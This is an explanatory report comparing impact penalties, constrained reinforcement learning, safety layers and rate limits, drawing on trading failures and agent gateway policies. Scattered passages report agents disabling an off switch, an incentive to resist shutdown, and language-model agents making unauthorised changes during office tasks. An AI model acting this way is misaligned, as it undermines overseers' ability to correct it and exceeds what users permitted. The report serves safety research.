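These worlds had at most a few dozen states and one obvious thing to break. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Damaging the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't affect its score but counts as a side effect.

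The program measures the damage by running the board forward for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, doing the same for a copy the agent never touched, and comparing the average positions of the green cells. It uses averages because some boards contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random, so no two runs of those boards match exactly.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO and a deliberately simple penalty of λ for each cell that differed from the starting state. The table shows side effects as fractions of the largest possible side effect.

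| Task | λ | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static board | 0 | 48% | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 42% | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 27% | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, static board | 0 | 76% | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 70% | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 53% | 0.10 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 0.28 |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 0.23 |
| | 1 | 29% | 0.10 |

On static boards, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but moderately reduced its performance. On boards with spawners, a penalty weight of λ = 0.5 raised damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09, about what an untouched pattern would show, to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying new cells to bring the board back towards its starting state. In tasks where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% and left the damage about the same.

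Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. They let the agent wander at random, trained a network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the reward. On four tasks, AUP agents caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of the side effects of agents without a penalty. On the task with spawners (39%), AUP agents also earned 11% more reward than agents without a penalty, while agents with the simple penalty usually earned nothing.

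Surprisingly, one nearly arbitrary goal can protect patterns unrelated to it. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve. On two of the static tasks, however, the simple penalty prevented more damage than AUP, though its agent earned less reward. They also tested the agents mainly on the boards used for training, and the agents stopped moving when the penalty weight was large enough. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) instead used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that could carry over to new tasks.

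### Undoing effects and delayed effects

The stepwise baseline stops the agent from putting the vase back on the belt, but it also removes the agent's reason to clean up after its own actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door.

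Penalties on side effects can also miss other delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, the fall has become part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, then compare the two. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch example, which uses a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch should be 250 on a goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. Without the simulation, the penalty is 1, because the agent could still disable the switch one step later.

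Simulation doesn't solve the problem with the door, because the agent is penalized for the future broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Lindner and colleagues add that the simulated agent does nothing after its first action, so a robot that jumps is penalized as if it would never prepare to land. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

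Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend returning to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Their method rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, but only those it could have achieved had it done nothing. In small gridworlds, this avoided both side effects and interference with the sushi. On the largest board, where the exact calculation ran out of memory, an agent using a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects per run, compared with 3 without it.

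To prevent harmful offsetting under that baseline, the designer can reward every state in which the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward may outweigh the penalty for new side effects, that some tasks never finish, and that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They propose using a causal graph to separate the consequences of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of the steps it took to complete it, which it may undo. That would handle both the vase and the door, but someone has to supply the graph, and they leave tasks without a clear end state as an open problem.

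A rate limiter never gives an agent a reason to undo its work, since it doesn't reward anything. But it takes no account of delayed effects, such as those of a drug that builds up in the body.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but it would crash a car on a winding road. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a side-effect penalty uses doing nothing as its baseline, an agent driving such a car wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley note the opposite danger, that an agent might conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

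Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline must be a safe policy, and that finding one for tasks that need continuous control is an unsolved problem. Krakovna and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, disagree about what the baseline is for. They treat it as whatever happens by default, good or bad, and use it to separate what the agent caused from what it didn't. This is reasonable in the sushi example but less convincing in the car example, because an agent that is already driving is responsible for what happens when it lets go of the wheel.

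The same difficulty arises with the pump, since "doing nothing" could mean either switching off or holding the last dose. A rate limiter avoids this ambiguity because it always measures changes from the last dose, even if that dose was wrong.

### Harmless changes and the choice of weight

Large changes aren't always bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because the plant shuts down if the weight is high and still releases toxic waste if it is low. A rate limit on the plant's valves would also fail to distinguish toxic waste from oxygen. AUP can distinguish them if the auxiliary goals reflect what people care about, but then the designer has to specify values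 again.

In chaotic environments, every action eventually changes almost everything, so a penalty on exact differences discourages all action. The suggested fix is to compare the probabilities of outcomes rather than single outcomes, as SafeLife does when it scores agents. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that used this idea in training.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction skips it. The corridor example supports both points. If the coin is worth 0.2, halving the weight from 10 gives 5, which is in the useful range. But no weight is useful when the coin is worth more than 2, and lowering the weight takes the agent directly from never moving to jamming the crate. An engineer must also choose a number for a rate limit,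 but can often derive it from how quickly a person can intervene or how fast an actuator moves.

### Impact penalties since 2025

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures remain limited to simple worlds because they require the agent to observe the full state of its environment. Some recent work tries to remove that requirement.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines AUP over the agent's beliefs about the state instead of the state itself. It also gives the agent five objectives in strict order, with low impact fourth and the task last. The weights are far enough apart that, within stated bounds, no task reward can outweigh the other objectives. In the corridor, such an agent would never press the button if it could avoid the penalty by standing still. These results are proved mathematically, not tested in experiments, and they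 depend on how well the agent learns each objective.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only harmful changes. The agent can then make improvements without penalty, but in Turner and colleagues' tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, carry the penalty over to language models. They replace the value functions with scores from several smaller models, and charge an action for how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. They also adjust the weight during use:

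λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η·(loss_t − target),

where loss_t is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. They prove that the long-run violation rate ends up at or below the target, if the default action never causes a violation and every other action gets a different score from it in at least one model's view.

They tested this on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. The results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

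| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |

At the loosest target, violations fell by about two fifths with no visible downside. But a language model counted the violations, and the same counts determined the default action, so that action was guaranteed a violation rate of 0%.

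The adjustment is also slow, whereas a rate limiter protects from the first step. With η = 0.1 and a target of 10%, each violation raises the weight by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01. If the weight starts at zero and the agent becomes safe only at 0.8, the agent will commit at least nine violations first. Overman and Bayati say the method doesn't suit very rare catastrophes.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which risk harming a team that isn't present. The penalty cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. It penalised harm to the absent team directly, so someone had already identified what to protect. A general impact penalty is supposed to make that step unnecessary.

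Other recent systems replace learned predictions with explicit descriptions of each tool. *POLAR* (2026) grades a planned tool call by whether another call can reverse it. The planned call gets full credit if its effect can be fully reversed, less if the effect can only be compensated for, and none if the effect is outside the system. This resembles relative reachability, except that reachability is specified in advance.

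Current agents still have the problem these methods address. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made a change nobody had authorized. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. On clear requests the figure was 4.1%. The benchmark lists the changes each request permits and counts any other change as a violation, however small or reversible, instead of measuring distance from a baseline. Such a list catches a single email to the wrong person, which a limit on the pace of actions would let through, but someone has to write a new list for every task.

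## How do constrained Markov decision processes compare with rate limits?

The weight on an impact penalty is hard to choose because it has no natural unit. In a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), the designer instead sets a budget for harm, and training finds the weight that keeps the policy within that budget. If the designer counts large changes in action as harm, the constraint becomes a soft rate limit.

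A constrained MDP adds a cost signal and a budget d to an ordinary MDP. At each step the agent receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t, and the problem is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·c_t] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many runs and γ is the discount factor. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call this the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning.

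Definitions of a constrained Markov decision process differ in what they average over. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes starting states in the average, so if each starting state is a patient, safe treatment of most patients can offset danger to a few. Tomilin and colleagues require the budget to hold from every starting state, but their experiments check only the average over test episodes.

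### The Lagrangian method

Most solutions charge the agent for cost and keep adjusting the price, λ, which is called a Lagrange multiplier. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, describe the procedure, which repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost, J_c.
2. Change the price to max(0, λ + η·(J_c − d)), where η sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under.
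3. Train the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost.

Suppose an abrupt increase in dose has a cost of 1 and earns the infusion pump's policy an extra 0.95 points of reward, and 30% of patients present a chance to make one. The budget is 0.1, the step size η is 1 and the penalty λ starts at zero. At first the policy takes every chance, so the average cost is 0.3 and λ rises by 0.2 per round. After five rounds λ is 1.0, which exceeds the extra reward, so the policy stops making abrupt increases. λ then falls to 0.9, and the policy makes them again. From then on, the long-run average cost is exactly 0.1, but 30% of patients still get an abrupt increase in every third round.

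Real networks change more gradually, but they can overshoot in the same way, because λ depends on the excess cost accumulated over past rounds. PID-Lagrangian methods damp the swings by also using the current excess and how fast the cost is changing.

The rule for adjusting λ also affects how well the agent performs. In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) used a simpler rule that raises λ by 0.01 after an episode that breaks the constraint and lowers it by 0.01 after any other episode. Under this rule, λ settles only when half of all episodes break the constraint. The paper reports that the agent reached its goals safely less often as a result.

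### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimization (CPO) in 2017 as an early way to train deep networks under a cost budget. It extends TRPO, the trust-region method that limits how far one update may move the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simplified version. Each update looks for the change in network weights, Δθ, that raises reward the most while staying inside the trust region and satisfying

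b·Δθ + J_c − d ≤ 0,

where b is the estimated effect of each weight on the cost. This is a straight-line approximation based on sampled data, so the new policy can still exceed the budget.

Sometimes no permitted update brings the cost within the budget. CPO then ignores reward and cuts the cost as fast as it can. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows that this can leave the policy stuck. For example, a drug might help at a moderate dose and harm at a high one, and a policy might sometimes pick the high dose. The fastest way to cut the cost may be to start the drug less often, so the policy never learns to start it and then choose the moderate dose. The paper's own example has the same structure, and in it CPO never raises the probability of taking the useful first step.

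### Turning a rate limit into a cost

A constrained Markov decision process can express the pump's rate limit by assigning a cost of 1 to every dose change larger than 0.05 and allowing an average cost of 0.1 per patient. The cost depends on the previous dose, so the state must include that dose.

If the budget is an expected cost of 0.1, a policy that makes one dangerous jump in 5% of patients passes, with an expected cost of 0.05. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 get a dangerous jump, and the budget allows 50 more. If the budget averages over starting states and 5% of patients have kidney failure, the 50 who get the jump could be all the patients with kidney failure. The modified sepsis policy of Jia and colleagues recommended the largest possible jump for 7.87% of patients, and it would also pass if each of those patients had only one such jump.

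Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 per five-minute step, a jump 24 hours into treatment counts as only 0.055 of a jump at the start, so a policy could make such a jump in every patient and still meet the limit. A designer can avoid this by not discounting the cost.

A fixed cost per violation also does not depend on the size of the jump, so a jump of 0.06 has the same cost as a jump of 1.0. Setting the cost to the excess over 0.05 fixes that, but then one jump of 0.8 has the same total cost as fifteen jumps of 0.1. With either cost, the designer loses the delay that a rate limiter guarantees, however low the policy's average cost was during training.

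In return, the policy can reserve large, sudden dose changes for the patients who need them. If blood pressure suddenly collapses in fewer than one patient in ten, the policy can immediately give each of those patients a high dose, which the rate limiter would prevent.

Li and van Kampen's flight controller adjusts its penalty weight automatically and applies the constraint at each step instead of to an expected total. It constrains |Δ|⁴/8, where Δ is the predicted change in action, and the penalty weight rises whenever this value exceeds a threshold. If the threshold corresponds to a change of 0.05, a jump of 0.8 produces a value 65,536 times the threshold. The weight then needs 65,535 steps with no change of action to return to its earlier level. One large jump therefore keeps the penalty on later changes high for a long time, but the penalty rises only after the jump has happened.

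### Chance and tail-risk constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any violation. A tail-risk constraint limits the average cost in the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. The table compares three policies for the pump.

| Policy | Expected jumps per patient | Patients with any jump | Average jumps in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in 5% of patients | 0.05 | 5% | 0.5 |
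| Ten jumps in 1% of patients | 0.10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| One jump in 1% of patients | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1 |

All three policies meet an expected-cost budget of 0.1. A chance constraint that allows jumps in at most 2% of patients rules out the policy that jumps in 5% of them, but allows the one that makes ten jumps in each of a few patients. Only the third policy keeps the average cost among the worst tenth of patients to 0.1.

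An expected-cost budget can replace a chance constraint, because the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues note that this substitute is stricter than necessary. An undiscounted budget of 0.02 would keep the share of patients with any jump to at most 2%, but it would also rule out the policy with ten jumps in 1% of patients.

Averaging safety over time steps makes the constraint too weak. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability that a whole run is safe with the average probability of being safe at each step, and notes that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for safety. For example, a pump that makes one dangerous jump per patient per day is still safe at 99.7% of its steps.

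Most of these methods give no guarantees about behaviour during training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with high probability, its method keeps violations close to the permitted level throughout training. The framework covers chance constraints and tail-risk constraints, which the paper calls percentile risk.

The proof requires a lot of data. Suppose a designer wants to estimate the share of patients with a jump to within one percentage point at each of 1,000 training updates, and to be 95% sure that every estimate is that close. For a chance constraint of 2%, one of the theorem's two sample-size conditions requires about 217,000 simulated patients per update. The number required by the other condition grows with the number of weights in the network. Mestres and colleagues used the method to train a humanoid robot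 and a small drone, but acknowledge that these experiments didn't meet all the theorem's assumptions.

### Carrying the remaining budget

An agent that can see how much of its budget is left can learn to keep every single run within it, instead of just the average. Wachi and colleagues define the remaining budget by

η_(t+1) = (η_t − c_t)/γ,

which starts at d. Without discounting, this is simple subtraction. If the pump may make two jumps per patient, the number in the state falls from 2 to 1 to 0. In Sauté RL, a 2022 method of this kind, the aim is for the budget to hold with probability 1.

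According to Wachi and colleagues, Sauté RL guarantees this only after training has converged. Until then, a policy can still jump when the count it observes is zero. A hard limit would require a separate supervisor that blocks further jumps once the count reaches zero.

### Safety layers

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, tried to prevent violations during training as well. They added a safety layer to the policy that corrects each action before it takes effect. A neural network first learns how actions affect a measured quantity z, such as a temperature or a distance:

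z_next ≈ z + g(s)·a,

where a is the action and g(s) is its estimated effect in state s. If the policy requests an action v that would take z over its limit Z, the layer applies the nearest action that doesn't:

a = v − λ·g, where λ = max(0, (g·v + z − Z)/(g·g)).

Here λ depends only on the current step, so unlike the Lagrangian multiplier, it doesn't need gradual adjustment. For a trolley with steps of 0.1 seconds, g is 0.1. If the trolley is at 0.95 metres, the wall is at 1 metre and the policy requests 2 m/s, then λ is 15 and the layer reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s, which would bring the trolley exactly to the wall. But like a barrier filter that checks only one step ahead, the layer may require harder braking than the trolley can manage.

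Dalal and colleagues left a small safety margin to allow for inertia. Their formula assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. They report no violations in simulations while the policy was learning. But they had first trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and those episodes could end in violations. Collecting that data on a real pump would be dangerous.

Later work relaxed some of these requirements. Yu and colleagues replaced the formula with a second policy that learns to edit the first one's actions and takes long-term cost into account. This method needs no model in advance, but it has to learn from violations. In the best cases, violations fell to one in 2,000 steps, which would be about one a week on the pump.

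Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, object that safety layers need an accurate model of the robot. They instead force the policy to be linear near the unsafe region, so they can prove that the robot will turn back. The proof applies after training and requires the action to affect the constrained quantity directly, so it wouldn't cover a limit on the position of a trolley whose controller sets only its acceleration.

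The table summarises what each method guarantees.

| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods and CPO | No general guarantee | Average cost within budget, if training succeeds |
| Chance constraint, by the method of Mestres and colleagues | Violations near the permitted level, with high probability | The same |
| Remaining budget in the state | None | Every run within budget, if training converges |
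| Safety layer | Limit holds at each step, if the model is right and a correction is possible | The same |
| Rate limiter | No change larger than δ | The same |

### How often do trained policies break their limits?

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares hard and soft enforcement of the same condition in controllers trained to choose how long to wait before acting again. When an override replaced any choice predicted to be unsafe, there were no hard violations. With a Lagrangian penalty instead, the best saved policies had violation rates of 8% on a pendulum and 35% on a quadrotor. By the end of training, these rates had risen to 43% and 59%.

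CRAX tests a wider range of methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. The table covers all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. A method wins a combination if it earns the highest reward among the methods whose policies were safe.

| Method | Safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring cost | 12% | 2 |
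| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 79% | 1 |
| Sauté (remaining budget) | 25% | 1 |
| P3O (penalty that rises after violations) | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS (a simpler relative of CPO) | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO (alternates between reward and cost) | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable but seldom earned the most reward. Sauté has the strictest goal, yet it usually exceeded even the average limit, so a guarantee that depends on convergence may be of little use in practice. The reward ranking is less certain because it depends on tuning. On one task, changing a single general PPO setting raised three methods' rewards from 25–34 to about 81, moving them ahead of FOCOPS.

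Final scores also don't show what happened during training. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods in a task where a humanoid had to walk below a speed limit. All four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's average excess across all of training was larger than the budget.

Wagner and colleagues counted the episodes that contained any violation at all. They set the budget to zero and trained each method on hard tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. These are the results for a simple robot that has to reach goals among hazards:

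| Method | Return | Average cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 14% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 21% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 32% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 53% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 66% |

Among these five methods, higher return always came with more violations. SB-TRPO, the method the paper proposes, requires each update to achieve only part of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve reward. It did much better on an easier task, with violations in only 1% of episodes.

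The usual budget in this benchmark is 25, so CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and SB-TRPO would all pass, even though they had violations in 14% to 32% of episodes. The pump's 5% problem therefore also occurs in an actual experiment. The average also hides how bad the failures are, since CPO's average cost of 9.3 works out to about 66 per episode with a violation.

A budget of zero is a problem for Lagrangian methods because the cost can never be below budget, so the multiplier can never fall. If the multiplier starts too low, the policy is unsafe for a long time, and if it grows too high, the policy stays overcautious. But when Wagner and colleagues raised the budget to 15, the other methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward. In CRAX, tightening PPO-Lagrangian's budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening the budget to 35 increased it.

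### What each method needs

Constrained MDPs usually need a simulator because training takes so many steps. Wagner and colleagues trained each policy for 20 million steps, and Tomilin and colleagues for 500 million. At five minutes a step, a single pump would take 190 years to collect 20 million. Any resulting guarantee applies to the simulated patients. If real patients respond differently, their average cost may be higher. A rate limiter needs no training data, and its guarantee is the same for every patient.

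Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, discuss drug dosing, where the learner must not harm the patient even once. Their method starts with a cautious controller based on an approximate patient model and gradually shifts control to the learned policy, state by state. In simulations of several critical systems, training stayed safe even when the model's parameters were off by more than 60%. The method reduces the need for trial and error, but someone still has to build the model and specify the safe range.

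With any constrained MDP, a clinician has to define harm in terms the computer can measure, such as blood pressure outside a given range, and decide how much of it is acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead learns the cost function from people's preferences and then applies a Lagrangian method. This spares the clinician from writing a formula, but the policy won't be penalized for any harm that the learned cost function misses.

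A rate limit doesn't require a definition of harm, so it restricts good and bad changes alike. A constrained MDP that penalizes only sudden changes has the same problem. If the agent controls a drug dose, for example, it could slowly raise the dose to an overdose without incurring a penalty. A penalty based on the patient's blood pressure would apply to the overdose but allow a sudden increase that saves the patient's life.

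A designer can combine a constrained Markov decision process with a rate limit by training the policy with a blood-pressure cost while a hard rate limiter restricts its actions. The limiter then slows any mistake that training failed to prevent, but it also slows emergency doses that the cost would have allowed.

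## Can software agents that act in discrete steps be rate-limited?

A rate limiter can cut a requested rise of 0.8 in a drug dose to 0.05 because a dose has a size, but it can't scale down an action such as deleting a database. Agents built on language models act mostly through tool calls, which are requests to other programs to take actions such as sending an email, issuing a refund or deleting a file. A call either runs or it doesn't, so a limiter can't apply part of a deletion. It also can't measure how much the action has changed when an agent sends an email and then deletes a file.

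Designers can still limit such an agent, but they have to choose something else to count.

### What a designer can count instead

Suppose an agent handles customer service for an online shop with 40,000 customers. The designer gives each call a weight w(a) and requires that

Σ w(a) ≤ B,

where the sum covers all calls in the last hour (or some other period) and B is the limit. If every call has a weight of 1, this is a frequency cap. If the weight is the amount of money the call pays out, it limits spending, and over a long enough period it becomes a cumulative budget. The designer can also restrict which sequences of calls the agent may make. The settings below are illustrative.

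| What the limit covers | Setting | Harm it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 30 a minute | One call that deletes every account |
| Money | $2,000 an hour | An email that insults every customer |
| Records changed | 200 an hour | A change to the one record that sets all prices |
| Customers reached | 1% a day | Sending one customer's address to a stalker |
| Sequences | No refund until the agent has looked up the order | A refund on the wrong order, correctly looked up |

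If a call would exceed the limit, the system has to refuse it, delay it or split it into smaller calls. Splitting works for an update to all 40,000 customer records, though at 200 an hour it takes more than eight days. Limiting the share of customers reached most resembles titration, because the shop can try a change on 1% of customers and check for complaints before going further.

The limit also depends on how the period is measured. If the counter resets at the start of each minute, an agent capped at 30 calls a minute can make 60 calls in two seconds, with 30 at the end of one minute and 30 at the start of the next. The sodium guidelines avoid this problem by limiting the rise in "any" 24 hours.

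All the weights except the simple count also require information about what a call will do before it runs. A refund request includes the amount, but a request to delete a storage volume may contain only the volume's ID, which doesn't show whether the volume is an empty test volume or holds a company's main database.

### Order limits and price bands in trading

Stock markets limited fast software long before anyone limited language models. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the American rule, Rule 15c3-5. Since 2011, brokers have had to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block apparent duplicates and orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, either individually or over a short period.

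EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to cap the value and volume of each order and the number of order messages they send. Firms must also have a throttle on repeated executions. After a number of executions that the firm sets in advance, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. An ordinary frequency cap, by contrast, lets the software resume as soon as the period is over.

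Exchanges also limit price movements. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, futures on the S&P 500 share index can't move more than 7% in either direction overnight, and if they move more than 3.5% within an hour, trading pauses for two minutes. The 7% rule is a magnitude limit and the 3.5% rule is close to a rate limit, but both apply to the market price, not to any one trader's orders.

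### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute fault. Its order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a flag that activated the old code.

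The old code once had a suitable limit. It counted the shares bought or sold for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code. In 2012 the eighth server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares, which left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

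Knight had limits, but they didn't stop the router. The account where the unexplained trades piled up had a $2 million position limit, but that limit wasn't automatically linked to the sending of orders. The staff's monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. A cap on order prices didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and these orders had arrived before then. The SEC also faulted Knight for checking for erroneous orders before they reached the router, with no adequate check between the router and the market.

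The table gives estimates of what some other limits would have done, assuming that Knight's positions grew steadily at about $2.5 million a second and that each dollar of position still lost about 7 cents, as it actually did.

| Limit | Router stops after | Position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| $10 million of new positions a minute | 45 minutes | $450 million | $31 million |
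| Shutdown after 100 trades per customer order | About 14 seconds | $35 million | $2.4 million |
| The existing $2 million limit, if enforced | Under a second | $2 million | $0.14 million |

Smaller positions would have moved prices less, so the actual losses would probably have been lower still. The limit on new positions per minute only slows the damage, so its benefit depends on Knight's staff having eventually stopped the router. A cap on the router's total orders would have needed to be loose, since the router, SMARS, normally handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. A cap per customer order could have been much tighter, because the fault produced an average of about 19,000 trades per customer order.

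Knight's staff also made things worse for a while. While looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running the old code too. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

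### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, from the US futures regulator (CFTC), links to the findings that CFTC and SEC staff published that September. These focused largely on one mutual fund's automated order to sell 75,000 index futures, worth $4.1 billion. According to *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* (2010), the fund's software aimed to make up 9% of trading, and officials found that automated selling of this kind can cause extreme price moves in a stressed market, especially if it ignores the price.

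The 9% target was a kind of rate limit, set relative to trading volume. Volume in the main index future rose to ten times its average level during the worst half hour, according to FIA, a futures trade association. At ten times the volume, a 9% target permits ten times as many sales per minute, so the limit loosened as the market was getting into trouble. A limit of a fixed number of contracts per minute would not have loosened. The fund's share of the blame remains open to dispute, since the critique finds few convincing explanations in the official report, but a relative limit loosens as volume rises whatever that share was.

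A pause seems to have helped end the fall. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software stopped trading in the main index future for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange didn't match them (IFM, 2011). The pause was meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. The price was at its low for the day when the pause began.

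After the pause, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but FIA reports that there were still far fewer orders waiting in the market than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee judged the pause to have worked well, though members thought five seconds might be too short if major news broke. Later in May, the SEC said it was working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks too.

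This is the best evidence here that a pause reduces harm, but it comes from a single afternoon with no comparison market. A pause that starts after an extreme fall will often come before a rebound, whether or not it causes one. Still, the timing matches to the second, which makes coincidence less likely. The evidence for order throttles is weaker, since the Knight case shows what a router can do without an effective limit but doesn't test one.

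The pause also depended on other traders, who used the five seconds to place new orders. No comparable group responds to an agent deleting files on a server, so pausing the agent helps only if a person or another program checks what it is doing.

### Limits on language-model agents in 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway through which a company can route its agents' calls. An August 2026 AWS announcement, *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, introduced two kinds of limits for the gateway, one mainly for cost and the other mainly for safety.

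The cost limits cap each user's requests, tokens and open connections. The announcement gives the example of an agent that retries a broken tool all night and uses up its token budget. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* lists goals such as absorbing traffic spikes and enforcing quotas. The goal closest to safety is blocking a particular caller by setting its rate to zero, and AWS's *Rate limit metrics* warns that such a block can take up to 30 seconds to work. Microsoft says the limits in its Databricks gateway are there to manage capacity and costs.

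For safety, AWS offers rules about sequences. Its older rules are written in a language called Cedar, which judges each request alone and gives the same answer whatever came before it. InfoQ (2026) points out that Cedar therefore can't enforce a running total, or stop an agent from contacting outsiders after it has read confidential data. A new language, Dogwood, can refer to the session's history. Developers write each rule as a permission or a ban with conditions on earlier events, as AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains. For example, a rule can:

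- require a bank transfer to use the account number that an earlier lookup returned;
- add up an agent's purchases and block the one that would exceed the budget, even if each is below the approval threshold;
- require a recorded human approval before a significant action.

The supervisor that Raman and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning works on the same principle. By default, the gateway denies any call that no rule permits. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a mode that only logs whether a call would have been allowed or denied under a rule, so a company can look for false alarms before enforcing the rule.

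Because these rules apply to each session separately, a budget of $500 per session allows $5,000 over ten sessions, unless another rule limits the number of sessions. The announcement has no figures on how much harm either kind of limit prevents.

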